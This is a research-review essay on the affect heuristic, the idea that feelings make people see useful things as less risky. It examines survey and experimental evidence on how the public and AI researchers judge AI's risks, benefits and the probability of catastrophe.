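Finucane and colleagues compare their results to the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil may rate the pupil's essays too highly. But an overall impression need not be a feeling. Someone can favour nuclear power because of their politics, or because people they trust favour it, and feel nothing in particular when they think about a reactor. Psychologists call this kind of overall evaluation an attitude.

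The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that researchers on the affect heuristic use "affect" for what is really attitude, while their readers take it to mean emotion. Finucane and colleagues' definition partly supports him. In a footnote, they describe affect as both a state people experience, such as happiness, and a quality people associate with a thing, such as goodness or badness, and they say they are concerned with both. The good-or-bad and nice-or-awful ratings that Alhakami and Slovic collected in 1994 would measure attitudes just as well.

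Sjöberg still considered emotion relevant. According to *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, he argued that researchers should distinguish worry from the properties of the hazard itself. It also reports that in his three Swedish surveys, each with more than 400 respondents, negative emotions were the strongest predictors of perceived risk. These results don't show whether the emotion or the perceived risk comes first. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* (2014) points out that much of the research assumes that affect drives risk perception and not the other way round. But a homeowner who concludes that the river is likely to flood will naturally start to worry.

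It is easy to read too much about cause into survey results. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* (2016), a study of illegal file-sharing, found correlations across people between perceived risk and benefit of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. It concluded that the benefits people see in file-sharing partly undermine their perception of the legal risk. But people might instead see more benefit in file-sharing because they think they won't get caught. The correlations are also small, with perceived benefit accounting for only 2% to 4% of the variation in perceived risk.

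An attitude would produce the same results as a feeling in all the surveys and vignette experiments. The two explanations predict different results only when a person's feelings change but their beliefs about the technology do not, which is why the mood experiments are so important. The tsunami experiment supports the feeling explanation, at least for judgments of risk.

Part of the dispute is about words. The fainter the feeling, the harder it is to say how it differs from an attitude, or what evidence could show that it was absent.

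### Do "risky" and "beneficial" just mean bad and good?

Efendić and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that people take "risky" to mean something like "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The two scales would then measure the same thing in opposite directions, and the inverse relation would reflect how people use these words instead of how they judge risks.

People readily rate two things as equally beneficial but very different in risk, which they would almost never do if that explanation were complete. Skagerlund's students gave golf and mountaineering similar benefit ratings (2.97 and 3.17) but very different risk ratings (2.28 and 5.07). Among the unhurried Australian students, the average across-person correlation was −0.12, far from the −1 we would expect if benefit and risk were two names for the same scale.

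The meanings could still overlap enough to explain part of the relation. If so, the relation should be weaker when the question has a definite unit, such as deaths per year, because it is harder to read "how many people die of this?" as "how bad is this?".

### Remembered examples

Researchers have mostly used questions about deaths to test a different rival, the availability heuristic. *How do people judge risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) compared it with the affect heuristic. When people judged how many die from various causes, the number of cases they could recall among their friends, family and acquaintances predicted their answers better than their feelings did. When they judged how much money to spend on saving one life, recall and feeling both predicted their answers well.

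Those results were correlations. Emir Efendić, the first author of the replication, then tried to manipulate both recall and feeling in *How do People Judge Risk?* (2021). Efendić asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, such as stomach cancer, homicide and fire. For each one, participants had to think of either two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it. About half the time, they also saw an unpleasant picture, such as a cancerous stomach lining or a car crash. They then estimated how many Americans die of that cause each year.

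Participants gave a median estimate of 30,000 deaths when they had to think of eight people, compared with 25,000 when they had to think of two. The pictures had no reliable effect on the estimates, but they also barely changed how people felt about stomach cancer. Feelings were already negative without the pictures, at 18.5 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), and fell only to 17.4 with them. The experiment therefore suggests that memory affects estimates, but it can't show that feelings have little influence.

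The memory manipulation was odd too. In 63% of cases, participants could not think of anyone who had died of the given cause. Asking for eight names may have worked partly as a hint that such deaths are common, and Efendić says this hint was the main goal. In his data, people who recalled more deaths also felt worse, and people who felt worse gave higher estimates, which is some sign that feeling plays a part after all. The statistical support for the full chain from recall to feeling to estimate is weak, because the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

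Availability alone also doesn't easily explain the inverse relation. Remembering accidents would make nuclear power seem more dangerous, but it isn't obvious why it would make the electricity seem less useful. Efendić didn't ask about benefits. Good and bad examples might compete for attention, so that someone who has just read about cheap electricity is less likely to think of Chernobyl. Or the examples might come with feelings attached, as Finucane and colleagues suggest, in which case memory and feeling aren't really competing explanations.

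### Do people infer that useful things are safer?

The inverse relation might also come from reasonable inference. People may assume that governments and companies work harder to make important things safe. If nuclear plants supply much of a country's electricity, for example, somebody has probably taken care to prevent accidents. A person who reads only about the benefits could reasonably conclude that the risks are a little lower than they had thought, with no feeling involved.

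If this explanation is right, information about benefits should affect perceived risk when people know little about safety, and affect it less when they have the safety figures. The nearest thing to a test is the vaccine experiment by Felgendreff and colleagues, in which the benefits affected perceived risk even though the table of side effects left little to infer. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because some participants may have counted the danger of the disease itself as part of the risk.

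Inferences about regulation don't explain as well why the high-risk vignettes lowered perceived benefit in the replication. If anything, those inferences would raise it, because a very dangerous thing that is still legal is probably very useful. People could have made some other inference, for instance that a plant prone to accidents will often be out of service. But then each direction of the effect needs its own explanation, whereas a single feeling about nuclear power would account for both.

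The best argument for the affect heuristic is that it explains the pattern with a single cause, and the tsunami experiment adds evidence that feelings can change perceived risk. This is not proof, because several modest causes together could produce the same pattern.

### When people know the subject well

Whatever causes the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, it does not operate everywhere. Yoav Ganzach reported in 2000 that financial analysts judged unfamiliar assets by their overall attitude to them. If an asset seemed good, they expected high returns and low risk, even though investors must usually accept more risk to get higher returns. When the analysts judged familiar assets, they expected higher returns from the ones they considered riskier.

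Efendić and colleagues list Ganzach's work among the studies that found an inverse relation, but do not mention this reversal. They also note that a 2019 study by Raue and colleagues did not find the inverse relation.

Ganzach's result suggests that people fall back on a general impression when they lack specific knowledge, which fits the idea of a shortcut. But familiarity doesn't necessarily provide that knowledge. Analysts can look up how a well-known asset has risen and fallen over many years, which tells them about its risks as well as its returns. Someone who uses a technology every day learns a great deal about its benefits, but may learn almost nothing about accidents that are rare or have not happened yet.

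## Do people judge AI's risks and benefits inversely?

In Germany, people who see more benefit in AI tend to see less risk in it. The link is weaker among academic AI experts, and a large survey in China found almost no link.

### The German scenarios

The German evidence comes from RWTH Aachen University. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the public, recruited to resemble the German population in age, gender, education and region, for *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They then compared these respondents with 119 academic AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). The latest version of that comparison is *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), published in *AI & Society*.

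Each participant rated 15 short scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71. The scenarios described what AI might do or be in ten years, from "improves our health" and "is humorous" to "determines warfare" and "destroys humanity". Participants rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how harmful to society, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers rescaled the six-point answers to run from −100 to +100. They left out harm to society because it was almost indistinguishable from personal risk (correlation 0.93).

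| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 35 | 19 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5 | 15 |
| Average overall verdict | −20 | −4 |
| Across-person correlation of risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.67 to −0.60 | −0.45 to −0.12 |
| Across-item correlation of risk and benefit | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.67 to −0.33 | −0.68 to −0.34 |

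To calculate the correlation across people, the researchers averaged each person's ratings over their 15 scenarios. The public's correlation of −0.64 is about as strong as the one Frank found among Americans for Covid-19 vaccines, although averaging removes some noise, which makes a strong correlation more likely. Differences in perceived benefit account for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk among the public and about 9% among the experts.

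The across-item correlation is harder to interpret, because some of the scenarios describe harms. People can judge "is misused by criminals" to be both risky and useless without relying on a mental shortcut. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios may have produced part of this correlation. The across-person correlation is less affected, since everyone's scenarios came from the same list.

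Participants also answered quickly. Half of the public finished within 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, even ignoring the other questions. Brauner and colleagues say the ratings probably reflect affective reactions more than careful thought. If the inverse relation comes from quick impressions, this survey was well suited to finding it.

### Why is the link weaker among experts?

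Perhaps experts make finer distinctions because they understand how AI systems work and can see that one development might be both very useful and hard to control. For example, the experts gave "can optimize itself" an average of 58 for benefit and 30 for risk. This explanation would fit Ganzach's finding that financial analysts relied on their general attitude only when they judged unfamiliar assets.

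Across items, the correlation between risk and benefit was the same for experts as for the public, so experts were just as inclined to rate the riskier scenarios as less useful. If experts were better at keeping risk and benefit apart, we would expect this correlation to be weaker for them too. Experts differed from the public in that those who saw the most benefit in AI overall were not much less worried about it than their colleagues.

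Brauner and colleagues also note that the experts' average ratings vary more from scenario to scenario than the public's, and they take this as a sign of more nuanced judgment. Some of that variation must be noise, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public, and averages over so few people are much less stable.

Another possibility is that experts disagree less than the public about whether AI is good. People who dislike AI are unlikely to make a career of it, and the inverse relation should be weaker in a group whose members feel much the same. The experts' individual ratings were slightly more spread out than the public's, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because an expert can give extreme ratings in both directions and still have a middling average.

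The sample is also a problem. The team contacted about 450 AI researchers, starting with their own professional networks, and 139 went on to the survey. Of the 119 who remained after quality checks, only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities. Another 51 said they were well-informed, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. Half had worked in AI for five years or less.

The confidence intervals for the two across-person correlations don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but differences between the groups other than expertise might. The experts were younger (median age 36.5, compared with 51), 93 of the 119 were men, and they answered in English while the public answered in German. The comparison therefore can't show that expertise protects people from the affect heuristic. It also can't show that the experts' lower risk ratings are more accurate, because nobody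 knows the right answers.

### How much risk and benefit count in the verdict

Participants' overall verdicts depended more on benefit than on risk. In a regression by Brauner and colleagues, members of the public who rated risk ten points higher, but benefit the same, gave verdicts 3.6 points lower on average. Ten extra points of benefit went with verdicts 7.0 points higher. For experts, the verdicts were 2.0 points lower and 6.2 points higher. Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts. Together, the two ratings accounted for 82% of the variation in the public's verdicts and 55% in the experts'.

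The researchers conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does. The gap between the two groups' risk weights is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. However, when scenarios are compared instead of people, experts marked down the riskier ones about as much as the public did. In that regression, ten extra points of risk lowered the verdict by 4.8 points for experts and 5.0 for the public.

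These regressions assume that people base their verdict on risk and benefit. If the affect heuristic is right, people form an overall impression first, and the rating from "negative" to "positive" might measure that impression, much like the good-or-bad ratings that Alhakami and Slovic collected in 1994.

The published correlations allow a rough check of whether an overall impression drives both ratings. If people instead judge risk and benefit separately and then weigh them, the two ratings should be positively correlated among people who reach the same verdict, because those who see more risk will usually need to see more benefit to reach it. If an overall impression drives both ratings, little correlation should remain once the verdict is held constant.

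The figures are consistent with people judging both risks and benefits from an overall impression of AI. They imply a correlation of about 0.04 between risk and benefit ratings among members of the public with the same verdict, and 0.00 among experts with the same verdict. This isn't proof, because weighing risks against benefits would produce a positive correlation, which a negative one from some other cause could cancel out. The same calculation across scenarios gives 0.78 for the public and 0.52 for the experts, as expected if people weigh risks against benefits. People may weigh pros and cons when they compare scenarios, while their general liking for AI pushes all their ratings in one direction.

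### Seeing AI as both useful and risky

People can see AI as both useful and risky even when the two judgments are negatively correlated. The German public gave self-driving cars an average of 22 for benefit and 36 for risk, both above the midpoint. It also considered some things, such as AI that creates valuable art, neither risky nor useful.

In China, it seems common for people to see both benefits and risks in AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) used a nationally representative survey of 10,294 adults, interviewed at home in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. Respondents rated their agreement, on scales from 1 to 7, with six statements about AI's benefits, such as convenience and efficiency, and eight about its risks, such as job losses and violations of privacy. The averages were 4.97 for benefit and 4.50 for risk, and the correlation between the two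 across respondents was +0.07.

With so many respondents, even that tiny correlation is statistically significant, but it probably doesn't mean that seeing more benefit leads people to see more risk. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would raise both scores here. People who rated their own AI literacy higher also agreed more with both sets of statements, and holding literacy constant changes the correlation to about −0.02. The safest conclusion is that perceived risk and benefit were unrelated, which is still very different from −0.64.

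The survey also distinguished several kinds of trust in automated technology, including a "trusting stance", or general readiness to trust it. People with a more trusting stance saw more benefit in AI and also slightly more risk, even after the researchers controlled for literacy and the other kinds of trust. Ding and colleagues call this "vigilant trust" and suggest that people who are open to a technology take in more information about it, both good and bad. They inferred this vigilance from the pattern of answers and did not measure it.

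Another kind of trust did fit the affect heuristic. People who believed that automated systems act in users' interests saw more benefit and less risk, and this belief was linked to perceived risk about three times as strongly as the trusting stance was. The belief is closer to liking a machine than a general willingness to try machines is, so perhaps only some forms of trust involve the feeling that the affect heuristic depends on.

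The correlations from China cover only 6,617 of the respondents, because the researchers excluded people who answered "do not know" to key questions. Of the full sample, 88% said they had never heard of generative AI such as ChatGPT, so many respondents were judging an idea more than a tool they knew.

A survey about medical AI also found little sign of an inverse pattern. In *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, Gu and Zhang (2026) questioned 697 people in China, mostly recruited through the messaging app WeChat. Perceived risk was almost uncorrelated with people's overall attitude to medical AI (−0.01) and their willingness to accept it (0.05), and had a weak negative correlation with trust (−0.16). The survey didn't ask about perceived benefit, so it can't test the inverse relation directly. But people with better attitudes to medical AI didn't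 see less risk, as they should have if a general liking for it lowered perceived risk.

Among students who use generative AI, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depends on the kind of risk and the kind of benefit. Du, Ning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 814 Chinese university students for *The impact of risk perception on perceived benefits of generative artificial intelligence*. Students who worried more about leaks of their personal data reported more benefit for their studies and skills. Those who worried more about false or unreliable answers reported less benefit in emotional support, daily life and leisure.

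Both results can be explained without the affect heuristic. Students who use AI heavily for their coursework may get more out of it and also share more data with it. Unreliable answers are both riskier and less useful, so worry about accuracy should lower perceived benefit. The evidence is also fairly weak. Du and colleagues tested 25 combinations of risk and benefit and found reliable links for only five. The answer options for benefit were also confusing, because students responded to statements beginning "I believe" on a scale from "never" to "often", with "unclear" near the bottom.

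### Why the results differ

Some studies asked people to judge AI as a whole, while others asked about specific scenarios. People rating AI as a whole can think of medical scans when asked about benefits and lost jobs when asked about risks. A scenario ties both ratings to the same development, which leaves less room to rate it high on both.

This can't be the whole explanation, because one European study found an inverse relation when people rated AI as one thing. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, asked 291 people, most of them from Poland, Portugal, the UK and Italy, how risky AI was and how valuable it was for society. Across people, the two ratings correlated at −0.31.

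| Study | Who took part | What they rated | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brauner and colleagues | 1,100 members of the German public | 15 scenarios; personal risk | −0.64 |
| Brauner and colleagues | 119 academic AI experts | 15 scenarios; personal risk | −0.30 |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | 291 people, mostly in Europe | AI as one thing; risks to privacy and society | −0.31 |
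| Ding and colleagues | 6,617 Chinese adults | AI as one thing; specific benefits and risks | +0.07 |

In a second study, Gabbiadini and colleagues had 399 people in the US and the UK rate the risk and social value of 25 AI applications. Applications rated as riskier tended to be rated as less valuable, with a correlation of −0.57. The correlation across people is unclear, because the text describes it as negative while the table gives +0.20. The ratings of particular applications also look wrong. Political propaganda chatbots are rated the most valuable and least risky application, and automatic translation is rated riskier than facial recognition. The researchers may have swapped the labels for risk and value. A swap would not change the correlation of −0.57, but the possibility makes the study a poor guide to which applications people fear.

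The wording of the questions probably matters a great deal. The German questions were very broad. People placed each scenario between "low risk" and "high risk", "useless" and "useful", and "negative" and "positive". Such questions are easy to answer from a general impression. The Chinese survey asked about particular effects. Someone can agree that AI saves time and that it threatens jobs without deciding how they feel about AI as a whole. If "risky" partly means "bad" to many people, specific statements should weaken the inverse relation, as they seem to have done here.

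It may also matter who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. The Chinese benefit statements were mostly about convenience and efficiency in daily life, while several of the risk statements were about society, so the two didn't conflict. In Germany, personal and social risk were so closely related that asking about one instead of the other would have made little difference. People answering quickly may not consider whose risk a question is about.

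Ratings of personal risk seem to mix an event's probability with its severity, which is another reason not to read them as catastrophe estimates. The German public gave "destroys humanity" an average personal risk of 42, lower than "knows my secrets" (46) or AI that decides on hiring and firing (58), so they can't have been rating only how bad each outcome would be for them. Many presumably took likelihood into account, since they considered the destruction of humanity fairly unlikely. The experts, who considered it very unlikely, gave it only 31.

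Country may also matter. The samples with clear inverse relations were mostly European, while the Chinese samples showed weak or mixed links. Ding and colleagues suggest that where AI is spreading fast with official support, people may see its risks as a normal part of progress rather than a reason to reject it. But the Chinese studies also used different questions, so researchers would have to give the same questionnaire in Europe and China to separate the effect of country from that of wording.

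### Which comes first?

All these surveys questioned people only once, so even a strong correlation could have explanations other than the affect heuristic. People who have found AI useful might play down its risks to avoid holding a mixed view, which is close to what Brauner and colleagues propose. Or people might judge the risk first and conclude that a system they can't rely on isn't much use. The direction of cause is also uncertain for trust. Ding and colleagues treat trust as a source of perceived benefit, but people who have benefited from a technology may come to trust it.

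A third factor could also influence both ratings. In the German survey, Brauner and colleagues measured "AI readiness", roughly how well people think they understand and can use AI. People with higher scores saw less risk (−0.18) and more benefit (0.27). Older people saw more risk (0.20) and less benefit (−0.18). These links could contribute to an inverse relation, but they are much too weak to explain most of it. Holding AI readiness constant would only change the correlation between risk and benefit from −0.64 to about −0.62.

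The relationship between self-rated knowledge of AI and perceived risk differed between Germany and China. In Germany, people with higher AI readiness, meaning they felt more at home with AI, saw less risk in it, while in China those who rated their AI literacy higher saw slightly more (0.16). Both measures are self-reported, and neither shows whether learning about AI changed anyone's mind.

These surveys also don't follow anyone over time. The German correlation could exist even if nobody ever changed their mind, and the Chinese result doesn't rule out people worrying less as they grow more enthusiastic. For example, after a good month with a chatbot, one person might move from 3 to 4 on benefit and from 4 to 3 on risk, while a neighbour moves from 5 to 6 on benefit and from 6 to 5 on risk. Both would now see more benefit and less risk, but the neighbour's ratings would be higher than the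 first person's on both scales in both months, so a survey in either month would show a positive correlation.

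## Does good news about AI lower estimates of catastrophe?

Good news about AI might lower estimates of catastrophe, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it does. One large experiment gave people good news about AI and then asked them about existential risk (human extinction or something about as bad), but the published article doesn't give the size of the effect. There is more evidence that bad news raises estimates, although feelings may not be the reason.

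### From a rating to a probability

The vignette experiments measured only ratings of risk in general. Someone who reads about AI detecting tumours may rate AI as slightly less risky because they are thinking less about lost jobs, without changing their estimate of how likely extinction is. Even AI researchers seldom name extinction as their main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named about twice as often or more.

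The size of the effect doesn't carry over to probabilities either. Reading about a technology's benefits lowered risk ratings by about 7% of the scale's length, but many people's estimates of catastrophe are too low to fall by seven percentage points. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power a 5% chance, which leaves much more room for the estimate to rise than to fall.

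Good news about AI could also reasonably raise people's estimates of catastrophe. If AI designs a new drug, people may like AI more, which would lower their estimates through the affect heuristic. But they also learn that AI is more capable than they thought, and more capable systems could do more damage. The two effects could cancel out, so an experiment could find no overall change even if people were relying on the affect heuristic.

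On the other hand, people may rely on their feelings more when judging the risk of extinction from AI than when judging the risks of nuclear power, because AI has never caused an extinction and there is no past rate to look up. The tsunami experiment suggests that feelings can affect how likely people think particular events are, though its participants judged personal misfortunes such as heart attacks.

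Researchers also need to say which disaster they mean. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the likelihood of "catastrophic harm" from various AI risks between 2025 and 2030. Their average estimate for false or misleading information was 12.8%. Presumably few of them meant that misinformation would wipe out humanity by 2030, so a change in this figure would be weak evidence of a change in p(doom).

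### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, applied the affect heuristic to such risks in the book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He argues that people usually know little about future technologies, so they judge them by feeling, and high expected benefits make the risks seem smaller.

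He gives himself as an example. When he first thought about these subjects, he expected smaller benefits from biotechnology than from nanotechnology, and worried more about an engineered virus than about misuse of nanotechnology. He expected the largest benefits from AI, which gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in detail, he still ranked the benefits in much the same order, but his worries had reversed. The technologies with the greatest benefits seemed to pose the most difficult risks, because they were the most powerful.

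The story resembles Ganzach's finding, cited by Yudkowsky, about how financial analysts judged unfamiliar and familiar assets. But it is one person's memory of how he judged three technologies, and it concerns anxiety rather than a stated probability. A simpler explanation for his early calm about AI could be that he hadn't yet thought of the ways it might go wrong.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. They may have been judging AI by how much they liked it, or they may not have known the arguments. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are worried about catastrophe have more reason to read about it.

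Yudkowsky's example involves enthusiasm, but the same reasoning applies to people who dislike AI. If they know little about it, their dislike should make catastrophe seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

### Headlines about AI

The experiments that come closest to testing whether good news matters had another purpose. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that a preoccupation with speculative future scenarios distracts society from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

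Three of the four groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI's existential risks, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

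Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated only AI's "capability", through a question about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. This wording combines two different judgments, since someone can think AI will be capable of destroying humanity and still think it very unlikely to do so. In the later experiments, participants therefore also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

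Hoes and Gilardi found that the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. The table compares people who saw these headlines with those who saw none. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so the p-values are adjusted for multiple testing.

| Capability to cause | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
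| Existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |

The changes are small, at 3% to 7% of the scale's length for existential harm. People could also change their estimates without the affect heuristic, since reading that AI might end humanity gives them a reason to think it could.

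The bottom half of the table is more relevant to the role of feeling. If the headlines made people feel worse about AI in general, their ratings of harms that the headlines didn't mention should also have risen. Those ratings rose in the first experiment, but the third doesn't clearly confirm the effect. A rise could also have another cause, because people who come to see AI as powerful enough to end humanity may also think it powerful enough to spread misinformation.

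Hoes and Gilardi graph the third experiment's average ratings for all four groups, but they don't report how much the headlines about benefits changed ratings of existential risk. That result would show whether good news lowers estimates of catastrophe. They also don't report how the existential-risk headlines affected how likely people thought existential harm was within ten years, which is closer to a catastrophe estimate than capability is.

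The data are public in the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers could calculate both effects. The second experiment would be especially useful because it also measured feelings towards AI. Researchers could use it to check whether the headlines about benefits made people feel better about AI and also lowered the perceived likelihood of existential harm. The results would still be on a scale from 1 to 10, and nobody knows how to convert that scale into percentage points of p(doom).

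### Does fear raise estimates?

Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested the effect of emotional tone in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, described in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants read one of three articles about AI risk, except for a control group, which read none of them. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

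Participants rated existential risk from 1 to 7 and estimated how likely it was within five and ten years. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one, and the likelihood estimates differed between groups in the same way. In the control group, 2% of people gave the highest risk rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The share giving the lowest rating fell to a third of the control group's.

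Johanna also asked participants what emotions they felt while reading. In a statistical analysis, fear accounted for much of the fearful article's effect. Participants also found that article less credible, which reduced its effect.

This is the most direct evidence here that fear raises estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it is seriously weakened by the fact that the articles differed in content as well as tone. Anyone who reads about promising efforts to reduce a risk has a good reason to think the risk is lower, whatever they feel. People may also have become afraid because they concluded that the danger was great. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

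The hopeful article also differed from the good news the Oregon students read. It was about making AI safer, so it resembled a low-risk vignette more than a high-benefit one. An article about AI curing diseases that didn't mention safety would be a better test.

If feelings do affect catastrophe estimates, dislike of AI may matter more than enthusiasm among Americans because it is more common. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares several recent surveys. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

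SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Evidently, some people find chatbots helpful and still think AI is likely to destroy humanity. But the poll can't show whether finding chatbots helpful made people less worried than they would otherwise have been, or whether a general dislike of AI explains the 53%.

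### An audience at Harvard

Hearing someone argue in person that AI will cause human extinction can change the probability people give for it within about an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, and then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, both helping him explain his case and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

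*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely without outside interference. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

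The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

The people who knew least about the subject changed the most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

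| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The general pattern would appear if people were responding to the arguments, which the experts had presumably heard already. It would also appear if the talk frightened people, since newcomers may be easier to frighten. Kestin and Soares didn't measure feelings. They report that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them, and they interpret this as a sign of updated beliefs, but a strong feeling could also make people more confident.

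The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The results therefore can't show how most people would respond. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

The main limitation of the Harvard survey is that nobody at the event heard a talk about AI's benefits. The survey shows that estimates of catastrophe can rise after an hour of argument, but not whether good news lowers them. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to a talk about AI's dangers, its benefits or something else.

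Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to their estimates. In the survey of experts, by contrast, the least informed were the least concerned. The difference may come from who attended, since people who know little about AI risk and aren't worried about it have little reason to go to such a talk.

### Optimistic researchers

Many AI researchers expect AI to turn out well but still give catastrophe a substantial probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance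 to extremely good outcomes.

So some optimists still see a chance of catastrophe, and some pessimists have hope. But optimism could still lower estimates of catastrophe. An optimist who says 5% might have said 15% if they were less enthusiastic, and would count among the 48% either way.

Comparing optimists' estimates with pessimists' wouldn't show whether good news about AI lowers estimates of catastrophe, because the survey question creates an inverse relation. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who gives 90% to the good outcomes has at most 10% left for extinction, while someone who gives them 30% has up to 70%. This constraint applies even to people with no feelings about AI. A fairer test would be to ask people how good AI's effects would be if catastrophe were avoided, then check whether those who expect greater benefits give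 catastrophe a lower probability.

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon".

O'Donovan and colleagues have published a newer survey than the 2023 one, but they chose not to ask for probabilities, arguing that such questions reveal little about how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were about equal and 9% said the risks were greater.

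Comparing the 54% with the 3% who named existential risk as their main worry doesn't show that optimism makes researchers dismiss extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Opinion may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can favour that policy without giving extinction a high probability.

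Survey evidence suggests that enthusiasm and worry often go together among researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. These figures concern AI's risks in general, not extinction.

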